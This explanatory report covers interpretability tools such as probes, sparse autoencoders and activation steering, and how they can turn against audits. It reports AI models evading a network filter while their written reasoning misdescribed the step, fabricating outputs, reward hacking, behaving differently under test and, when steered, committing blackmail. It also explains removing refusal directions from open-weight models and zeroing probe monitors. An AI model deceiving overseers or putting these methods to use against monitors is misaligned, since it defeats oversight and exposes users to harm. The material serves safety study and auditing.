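# How tools for inspecting and editing AI models can be turned against the systems they audit

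## What the tools read and what they change

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Researchers have built tools that identify some of what a language model represents while it processes a text, and tools that alter those representations. AI developers and government testers use these tools to check whether a model is safe. People can also use them to remove a model's safeguards, plant false facts in it, alter its answers without the user's knowledge, or undermine the monitors that safety checks rely on.

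### Weights and activations

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, determine how it computes those probabilities. A large model has billions of weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next unless someone changes the file that holds them.

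Activations, by contrast, exist only while the model runs. At each layer, the model produces a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of entries long. Each such list is an activation, written h below. Nobody decides in advance what the entries of h stand for, and a person can't tell by looking at them. But many concepts affect activations in a fairly regular way. Formal text, for instance, tends to shift them in a similar way whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a pattern a direction and can write it as a list of numbers as long as h.

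### Reading an activation

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept off a model's activations. In its usual form it is a weighted sum with a threshold:

s = w · h + b, with a flag if s > t

Here w is a list of the probe's weights (separate from the model's), b is a constant and t is the threshold. Suppose an activation had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had w = (1, 0, 2) and b = 0. The score would be 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so a probe with a threshold of 2.5 would flag the activation. To find w, researchers typically collect activations on texts they have already labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit the weights so that the scores separate the groups. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms.

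Probes take so little compute that they can run on everything a model does, which makes them the natural choice for an internal monitor, a detector that checks activations for signs of unwanted behaviour. A probe can only detect a concept that someone has thought to train it on. A high score means only that an activation resembles the labelled examples. A probe for dishonesty may score high because the model is lying, or because it is processing a novel about a liar.

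A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a separately trained network with two halves, an encoder E and a decoder D:

z = E(h), ĥ = D(z)

The encoder turns the activation h into a list z, which is usually much longer than h but has nearly every entry at zero. The decoder uses the few nonzero entries to build ĥ, an approximation of h. Training rewards a close match between ĥ and h and penalises the use of many entries at once. Each entry of z is a feature, and the decoder stores one direction per feature, so ĥ is roughly a sum of a few directions, each scaled by how active its feature is. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking through the texts that activate it most and writing down what they have in common. *White-Box Interpretability*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists labels such as "strategic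 manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". It is easy to read too much into these labels, because each is a guess at what a set of examples shares. The approximation is also imperfect, and an auditor who looks only at features will miss anything in the difference h − ĥ.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which keeps the encoder and decoder but passes ordinary prose between them. Both start as copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a short description, and the other learns to recover the activation from that description alone. The training score depends only on how closely the recovered activation matches the original. It doesn't directly require the description to be true or even readable,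 though the descriptions did become more informative over training on the team's tests.

### Changing what a model computes

Activation steering adds or removes a direction while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The steering vector v is the direction, and α sets how strongly to apply it. A positive α pushes the model towards the concept, a negative α pushes it away, and too large an α garbles the output. One common way to get v is to run the model on pairs of texts that differ mainly in the concept and subtract one set of activations from the other. During steering, the model continues computing from the modified activation h' as if it had produced h' itself. The weights never change, so the model behaves as before when the operator stops adding the vector.

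Knowledge editing changes what a model says about specific facts without full retraining, often by altering a few weights. In symbols, an editor replaces a block of weights W with W + ΔW and chooses ΔW so that, for example, the model names a different city as the seat of some company. A good edit, from the editor's point of view, survives rewording of the question and leaves neighbouring facts alone. The change is part of the file from then on. Every copy carries it, and a user who asks about the company gets the new answer with nothing to mark it as altered. (Fine-tuning, the more familiar way to change a finished model, is further training on new examples and usually shifts far more of the weights.)

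### Auditing from outside and from inside

An audit is a search for unwanted behaviour or hidden properties in a model, usually before release. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, classes auditing as a form of oversight, along with monitoring a model during training or use and investigating incidents afterwards.

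A black-box audit examines a model's outputs, meaning its answers, actions and chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning that many current models write before they answer). A white-box audit also examines the model's activations or weights, so the auditor needs white-box access, the ability to see or change them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives an example of what access to a model's internals can add to output tests. (The two models share the same weights, but Fable 5 is the general release with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners.) In one transcript, Mythos 5 started from a prewritten partial reply that recited a fictitious manual of harmful content. The model continued briefly, then stopped, acknowledged what it had written and refused to go on. An output test would count this as a pass. However,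 NLA descriptions of the activations repeatedly mentioned a test of whether the model would comply, which the model's own text never did. Anthropic could not tell whether this suspicion had contributed to the refusal. The model still passed, but the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave when it does not suspect a test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal or stated recognition that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues describe the gaming of evaluations as a growing threat to audits. This threat is probably the strongest reason to inspect a model's internals, because better-written test questions only help until the model recognises those too.

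White-box access doesn't remove the need for good test material. An activation exists only when the model processes text, so a probe can't flag a behaviour that no test triggers. Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's partly avoids this problem, but it requires a trustworthy copy of the original. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons, the model's small computing units, in fine-tuned and original models, and presents methods that help an auditor find trained-in behaviour from the weights.

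### Internal monitoring in 2026

Anthropic's June system card describes in unusual detail how a developer uses these tools. The company trained probes for concerns it had chosen in advance, including dishonesty, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high training score without doing the task as intended). It ran them on every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. A Claude-based pipeline clustered and filtered the transcripts with the highest probe scores, and staff reviewed the most worrying by hand. A Claude-based investigator with access to interpretability tools, mainly an NLA, then looked for places where the internal evidence conflicted with the written reasoning.

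In a test that forbade direct internet access, Mythos 5 disguised a web address to get past a filter, while its visible reasoning presented the step as a check on whether the network was reachable. The NLA descriptions explicitly mentioned the trick. In another case, the model described an image it had never received, and the descriptions suggested fabrication. A probe for boredom also turned up a case of reward hacking. Anthropic cautions that NLAs can hallucinate, and that a description shows which concepts the model associates with its situation but doesn't show that it reasons with them or acts on them. The web-address case is fairly convincing because anyone can check the disguised address in the transcript. The evidence is much weaker when it consists only of the description.

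The most careful part of the card concerns grader awareness, the internal representation of being scored during training. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each coding transcript, ran the NLA on them and had a Claude grader judge the results. It then checked the pattern with probes it had built separately, from pairs of sentences with and without a mention of grading, and the two methods broadly agreed. SAEs failed to measure grader awareness at all, so an auditor with only SAEs might easily have reported that there was none. Anthropic attributes this failure either to missing features or to a poor procedure for interpreting them.

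A monitor that read the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did. The comparison is rough, because that monitor searched for a proxy (references to instructions that did not exist) and some of the NLA's extra flags may be errors.

Anthropic also ran a steering experiment, in which its researchers pushed activations away from grader awareness with three different vectors. They used a fourth vector, made from a meaningless pair of sentences, as a control, and kept the steering weak enough that the quality of the text barely suffered. The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, drew less attention to its own good conduct and announced less often that it was following instructions. Its training reward for behaviour also fell. So the representation did affect the answers, though mostly their style, and Anthropic saw no egregious rise in misaligned behaviour.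 The experiment used a version of the model that differed in important ways from the final Mythos 5.

By November Anthropic had turned this kind of review into a score. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the system card for the successor model Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model rates each audit transcript from 1 to 10 on what the internal readouts show. A score of 6 or more means the readouts tie a state to a concrete choice the model made. For evaluation awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because readers need that estimate to decide how much to discount the rest of the audit.

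Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from a long-term effort to understand models completely towards tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Lindsey argues that reading outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several laboratories, had warned that written reasoning might be a fragile source of evidence.

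The Mythos 5.2 result shows that the model can leave its reasoning out, but not how often it does so when something is at stake. Taylor and colleagues still rate the chain of thought as the most informative signal available. They report that simple probes are starting to appear in production systems, while more advanced white-box methods remain too immature for broad safety-critical use. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Developers are therefore likely to rely more on these internal tools before anyone knows how reliable they are, including under interference.

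### Who or what can turn the tools

Interference can come from several places, and they differ a good deal in what they can reach.

- Someone who holds open weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and a download brings full white-box access that the developer can't take back. The tools are often free too: Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released training code and finished NLAs for popular open models.
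- The provider. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can steer it while users see only the answers. Anthropic's first release of Fable 5 included hidden interventions, which the company had replaced by 11 June 2026. The provider also decides what outside auditors may look at.
- A supplier of tools. Few auditors build everything themselves. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, for example, published an improved reading tool with its code, ready-made files and a demonstration on the public site Neuronpedia. There is no sign of anything wrong with that release, but a supplier who altered such files, or the labels on an SAE's features, could change an audit's findings without touching the model.
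- The training process. It has no intent. It adjusts weights towards whatever scores well, and if a monitor's reading feeds into the score, the reading may improve while the behaviour stays as it was. Anthropic never used probe scores as a direct training signal, though it did sometimes fix training problems that the probes had brought to light.
- The model itself. A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. Models also do part of the auditing now: Anthropic's investigator runs on Claude, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to help choose which neurons to examine. If a model in that position misreported what it found, the error would enter the audit through the auditor.

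## Why a tool that reads a model can also change it

When researchers want to confirm what some part of a model's activations represents, the most convincing thing they can do is change that part and see whether the behaviour changes with it. If the test succeeds, they have an explanation of the behaviour and also a way to control it. The worry about misuse rests on an argument with four premises:

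1. The best way to confirm that a representation matters is to change it and see the behaviour change as predicted.
2. Researchers who can turn a representation down can usually turn it up.
3. Nothing in the method ties it to an auditor's aims.
4. People other than auditors can get the access that the method requires.

If all four premises hold, anyone with that access can also use a well-confirmed reading to control the model. Each premise is roughly true, but the control is often weak or damages the model, and people can sometimes get it without understanding the model at all.

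### One vector, two uses

Suppose that a model's activations had only three entries. A researcher averages the activations on formal texts, subtracts the average on casual texts and scales the result to length 1. This gives a unit vector for formal tone, v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Some new sentence then produces the activation h = (2, −1, 1). The reading for formal tone is the dot product of the two:

h · v = (2 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 0.8) = 2

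To make the model more formal, the researcher adds the vector, here with a strength of 3:

h' = h + 3v = (3.8, −1, 3.4), and h' · v = 5

To remove formal tone, the researcher subtracts the vector multiplied by the reading:

h'' = h − 2v = (0.8, −1, −0.6), and h'' · v = 0

Adding αv changes the reading by exactly α, because v · v = 1. So anyone who has v for detection can also use it for steering, and can bring the detector to zero by subtracting v times the reading.

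Steering along v is certain to change the reading, but the text becomes more formal only if the model's later layers use this direction, which nobody can tell from v alone. Steering can also disturb other concepts. Suppose that u = (0, 0.6, 0.8) is the direction for politeness. Its reading rises from 0.2 on h to 2.12 on h', although the researcher never meant to change politeness. Real models represent far more concepts than an activation has entries, so many directions overlap as u and v do.

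*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods that use a single vector w both for detection, with h · w, and for steering, with h + αw. One method, which trains w for both tasks at once, did well at both. Course notes from Northeastern University describe the underlying idea, that concepts correspond to directions, as "surprisingly accurate".

Detection and steering don't always use the same list of numbers. A good detector may give weight to entries unrelated to formality because this cancels out a distracting pattern, and such a detector makes a poor steering vector. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore treats an SAE's encoder as the half that detects a concept and its decoder as the half that generates it. But an SAE comes with both halves, so anyone who downloads one to read features also gets the directions for steering with them. Similarly, a user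 of the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built could in principle edit a description and rebuild an altered activation from it.

Shone and Dunlap needed no extra training. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the activation, so they treated each neuron as a steering vector that the model already contains. In open-weight models, the neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered the models about as well as trained steering vectors did.

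### Confirming a reading by changing it

Labels based only on reading a model can be badly wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that a neuron may seem to represent different concepts depending on which collection of texts researchers look at. They prefer steering as a test because it is a causal experiment. If turning up a feature makes the model bring baseball into its answers to unrelated requests, the label "baseball" is probably right.

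Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example from Anthropic in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two features for green became active. Similar texts activated both most strongly, and both made similar words more likely. Turning down one feature changed the answer to red, but turning down the other did not change it. The second feature concerned colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green and turned that feature down, the model gave the code for blue.

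They then collected ten groups of lookalike features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given question. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. With information about which later features each candidate connects to and which words it makes more likely, the score improved to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers picked them to be confusing. Still, the usual way of labelling features was barely better than chance here, so an auditor who never intervenes could easily watch the wrong feature.

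The team used the same test in a safety investigation. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises a well-known blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several similar features related to desperation, only one made the model blackmail when amplified. The researchers had identified the feature worth monitoring by producing the behaviour they were worried about.

Other confirmations work in the same way:

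- Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions perfectly, but got only 48.1% right once they added a statement that the user meant harm. Turning down a single feature brought accuracy back to 93%. This supported their account of why the model gave wrong answers, and it also stopped the model from withholding the right ones.
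- Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. They identified small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and steered them to change the answer.

Some useful readings don't need this kind of confirmation. Researchers can test a probe on labelled texts held out from its training, and a probe that sorts them correctly is useful even if the pattern it detects has no effect on behaviour. Anthropic uses features found in one transcript as probes on others, without any intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked NLA descriptions partly by varying the prompts. The premise applies to the stronger claim that a representation causes a behaviour, which is usually the one an auditor cares about.

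A more awkward problem is that understanding how a model works doesn't always show how to control it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a model tells an editor where to change it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of the sentence (for instance, the Space Needle in a sentence about which city it is in), so that the model lost the answer. They then restored activations from an undisturbed run, a few layers at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back.

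When researchers edited the same facts at different layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked. Knowing where the fact seemed to be raised this to 94.8%. Locating a fact was therefore almost no help in editing it, even though the locating method was itself an intervention on the model. This counts against the idea that better understanding automatically gives better control. It offers little reassurance, though, because at every layer tested except the last, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability.

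In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that a fact can be readable in a model but still hard to change through individual neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented related concepts.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, raise the opposite difficulty, that an edit can succeed even when the reading behind it is wrong. They studied the attention heads of Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Attention heads are the components that move information from one token to another. Following an earlier study, they used probes to pick the 16 heads out of 1,024 that best separated true answers from false ones. Simple steering at these heads made the model more truthful, while the same steering at random heads mostly did nothing.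 Many researchers would have accepted this as enough evidence that the probes had found the right heads.

Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each location. With these optimised edits, editing random heads worked about as well as editing the heads chosen using probes, and often nearly as well as training across all the heads. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, 5 matched the full result, though none of the 5 had high probe accuracy. The original contrast between chosen and random heads was probably an artefact of weak edits.

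A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a reading unless the researchers also show that similar edits elsewhere fail. An auditor has to do this extra work, while a person who only wants the changed behaviour can skip it. The result is also bad news for monitoring, because someone can change a behaviour at a place that the monitor doesn't watch. (The optimised edits did require training on pairs of true and false answers, so they are closer to a very localised form of fine-tuning than to adding a ready-made vector.)

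### How reliably steering works, and what it costs

Changing the sign of α in the formula h + αv switches between strengthening and weakening a concept, but the effects in actual models are less symmetrical than the formula suggests.

The most careful test is Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The seven behaviours tested included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, hallucination and a preference for survival. Raj built the steering vectors from pairs of contrasting answers and pushed each behaviour up and down in each model, for a total of 56 cases. In each case, Raj looked for the setting that had the largest effect without lowering scores on three standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions.

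With a limit of 1 point, only 24 of the 56 cases had a usable setting, and only 9 of those 24 settings (37.5%) held up on the new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings held up (72.7%), and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did (76.8%). Some failures at the 1-point limit may be due to small samples. Across all the frozen settings, steering modestly raised the probability of the intended answer, by about 12 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

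These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and free text was less obliging. A judge model scored free-text answers from 0 to 4 for three of the behaviours:

- Sycophancy moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when Raj turned it down and 2.77 when Raj turned it up.
- Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when turned down, but it also fell slightly, to 2.51, when turned up.
- Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions.

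The free-text test used only 24 prompts per behaviour, and nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings, so the small differences may mean little. But the hallucination result makes sense if any strong push disturbs a model enough to make it hallucinate more. In that case, it is easier to make a model less accurate than more accurate, which would favour misuse.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with simple role-playing prompts on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the intended behaviour. They report these averages for four of their five categories:

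| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen dispositions a model already has, but is poor at supplying knowledge. For example, no single change to the activations will supply the details of Curie's life at the right moments. Misaligned behaviours were among the easiest to steer, and for hallucination the steered model scored over 60 points higher than the prompted one. This effect is far larger than the one Raj found. The two studies differ in their prompts, judges and limits on damage, so neither number is a reliable measure of how strong steering is in general.

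As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, the intended behaviour first grew and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant. Over all trials, the average coherence score was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. They found no simple way to predict which behaviours would respond to steering. The distance between the positive and negative examples had practically no correlation with success (r = −0.045).

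Steering can do what the operator wants and still do a lot of damage elsewhere. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini safer by turning up a refusal feature. At their stronger setting, the model refused 96% of unsafe prompts on one test, up from 58%, but it also refused 68% of the safe prompts, up from 6%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 36.0%, where guessing would give 25%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fell from 82.5% to 35.6%. The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the loss. A weaker setting raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 91% and lowered the MMLU score by about 10 points.

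Even with the 3-point limit on the three protected benchmarks, Raj found that accuracy on GSM8K, which was not one of them, fell by 10.24 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear drop individually, because each used just 64 questions. Still, someone who checks a steered model on a few standard tests can easily miss such a loss.

How much these side effects matter depends on who is steering the model. An auditor who wants to know what a feature does can tolerate clumsy output for a few transcripts. A company that secretly steers a commercial product must keep the answers good, or its customers will notice. Someone who only wants the model to produce falsehoods may hardly care if it gets worse at maths.

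### Aims and access

Raj reasonably calls activation steering "inherently dual use". The operator picks the direction, the sign and the strength, and the method works the same way whatever the purpose. O'Brien and colleagues turned refusal up to make a model safer, and other researchers have turned it down to remove the safeguard. Safety researchers' choice of which vectors to build offers little protection against misuse. They build vectors for deception, sycophancy and refusal because those behaviours matter most, and a person who wants to misuse a model will be interested in the same ones.

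Access is a more serious obstacle. Someone who can reach a closed model only through its ordinary interface can send and receive text, but can't read the model's activations or add vectors to them. A provider could also let outside auditors read activations without letting them change any. A vector made for one model also doesn't readily work on another. Raj extracted the directions separately for each of the four models, and the places where steering worked best differed between them.

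For open-weight models, these barriers mostly disappear. Neuronpedia lists SAEs for the Gemma, Qwen, Olmo and gpt-oss families, including sets from Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Users of these models don't have to train a reading tool, and may not need one if comparing the model's activations on two sets of texts is enough. Keeping weights closed doesn't stop the provider's own staff. How much of this material researchers should publish is a separate dispute.

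### What the tools add to prompting and fine-tuning

A sceptic can object that none of this matters much, because people already change models by prompting and fine-tuning them, and there is fairly good evidence for this objection. Wu and colleagues tested steering on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts in each of their main test sets. A judge model scored every answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and failing any of these lowered the total sharply. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning, and most steering methods, including those that used SAEs, scored well below both.

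Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this was unfair to SAEs, since many of the features had poor labels. They chose features by matching them to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Steering then came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still did not match prompting. They add that prompting has a built-in advantage on such tests, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

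Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, compared steering with direct instructions as ways to control the type of question models write about a given topic, such as a question about causes or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, steering worked better for five of the seven types. However, Morise reports the best result over many steering strengths, which gives steering more chances than the instruction had.

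For safety, too, a prompt can be the better tool. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, that told Phi-3 Mini to consider safety. It raised refusals of unsafe prompts only to 69.5%, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by less than a point. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded 29% of the time with the prompt, compared with 33% with the strongest steering.

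So a person who wants a model to talk like a pirate can just ask it to. The tools are useful for things that a prompt can't do, or can't do unnoticed. The model may refuse to follow a prompt or may repeat it to the user, and an investigator may find it in a log. A steering vector leaves no text in the conversation. It can also work where the model would refuse a request, as when steering led Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail that it had otherwise refused to commit.

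Steering needs less preparation than fine-tuning and is easier to undo. Bas and Novak used 200 examples per behaviour, and Shone and Dunlap used neurons that required none. Steering doesn't change the weights, so an inspector who later compares them with the originals will find no difference.

The tools also give direct control over the measurements used to audit a model's internals. Prompting or fine-tuning may happen to lower a probe's score, but someone who knows the probe's direction can set the score to zero at that point in the model, as in the example with formal tone, without changing any part of the activation at right angles to that direction.

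## Removing safeguards and planting behaviour in models with public weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters and publish a changed copy under a new name. They might weaken the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, or use knowledge editing to plant false facts or hidden reactions in a model that otherwise behaves normally. Researchers have documented weakened refusals well in both old and recent models. The evidence on planted facts is more limited, and most of it comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

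### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied refusal in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a single direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones and also controlled refusal. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones as well. For example, with the direction added, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

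The two tests give stronger evidence together than either does alone. Removing a direction might stop refusals simply because it damages the model, and adding one might cause refusals because it disrupts the model's processing. If removing a direction stops refusals, adding it causes them, and the model's other abilities stay mostly intact, the direction is probably part of the mechanism that determines whether the model refuses.

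The team could also write the change into the weights without further training, producing a copy that no longer refuses and needs no steering. Three Qwen models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of a standard set of 159 harmful requests before the change, and to between 78% and 84% after it. Llama 2 models resisted the change much better when they ran with their developer's default system prompt, but anyone running a private copy can remove that prompt.

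All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Refusal on a benchmark of harmful tasks fell from 29–85% to 0–3% across four open-weight families. The weakness has therefore persisted through more than two years of changes in how developers build and train open models.

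### Why a trained refusal can be so shallow

Refusal training mostly teaches a model when to decline. It doesn't remove the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, so a person who disables refusal doesn't need to teach the model anything.

A model can still recognise harm after its refusals are removed. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for the harmfulness of a request and for refusing it. A model could therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) provides similar evidence from three model families. A probe of the models' moral representations was perfectly accurate before and after the researchers removed the refusal direction.

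The two directions do overlap, though. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared them in five models and found cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A change aimed at refusal could therefore also disrupt an internal monitor that relies on the shared part, even if a newly trained probe could still distinguish the requests.

Refusal also seems to depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. The probability of a whole answer splits into two factors:

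P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier hypothesis that safety training mainly affects how a model opens its reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time, and that after any other opening it gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. It then gives harmful answers 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% of the time. If a change lowers the share of refusing openings to 60%, that figure rises to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, even though the model continues from each opening exactly as before.

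Xiong and colleagues tested the idea by comparing how steered and unsteered copies of the same model predicted prewritten harmful answers, token by token. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens, after which the gap shrank and levelled off. This suggests that safety training had mostly shaped how the unsteered model begins an answer, and had done less to discourage harmful text later on. A high refusal rate in the released model is therefore poor evidence of how copies that other people have changed will behave.

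### How well the single direction has held up

Later work has made the picture more complicated without making the safeguard look much stronger. In the same test across three families, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing one direction took refusal of harmful requests from 100% to zero in a Qwen model and from 57.5% to zero in an OLMo model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. So one direction was enough in two families and did about half the job in the third. (OLMo's starting rate ranged from 25% to 62% depending on the requests and the test set-up, which is a good reason to distrust any single refusal rate.)

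Models refuse some requests because they are dangerous, and others because they are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, with the safety-related ones most alike. But steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. Analysis with SAEs suggested that the different kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features shape the style of the refusal. The claim that refusal is a single direction is therefore wrong about what the model represents, but it is still a fairly good guide to how easily someone can control refusal.

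Models that reason in writing before they answer are a more important exception. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that whether such models refuse depends on the chain of thought as well as on the refusal direction. In one set of tests on a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, steering reversed refusal in only 39% of cases. Working through why a request is harmful may give a model a second chance to refuse it. However, anyone who holds the weights also controls the reasoning, so it would be unwise to rely on this as a safeguard.

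### Steering that weakens safeguards by accident

These experiments were meant to weaken refusals, but an operator can also weaken them by accident. In the earlier example, steering towards a formal tone also changed the politeness reading. Similarly, any steering vector that points partly away from the refusal direction lowers the refusal reading.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then counted how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered. For plain requests, the rate usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests were combined with simple, well-known attacks, it often rose by more than 30 points. Across all the tests, the changes ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57. In an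 extreme case, steering a 14-billion-weight Qwen model towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42% without any attack.

A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect on safety. Steering models towards sycophancy made them less safe, as one might guess, but steering them towards hostility to LGBT people made them refuse more. A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect much better. Under the attack that gave the clearest pattern, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest. Removing the overlapping part of a vector reduced its effect on safety, which supports the view that the overlap causes the problem.

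Xiong and colleagues studied a more ordinary situation, in which a developer steers a model to improve the product and attackers can only send it text. One of their vectors made models more willing to answer, and another made them write in JSON, a standard data format. Both had the intended effect. For example, the share of valid JSON from Llama 2 7B rose from 61% to 74%. But on 400 harmful requests, the first vector raised Llama 3 8B's share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's from 0% to 11.5%. Steering also made existing attacks more effective. One automated attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the first vector.

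The 38.5% figure is the less surprising of the two, because the team built that vector as the opposite of a refusal vector and applied it to every request, harmful or not. The JSON result is better evidence that harmless steering can weaken safeguards. A likely explanation is that an answer that has to begin as JSON can't begin with the usual apology. The paper also reports that steering moved about 60% of harmful requests into the region of harmless ones, but this figure means little because it was measured on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and such maps distort distances.

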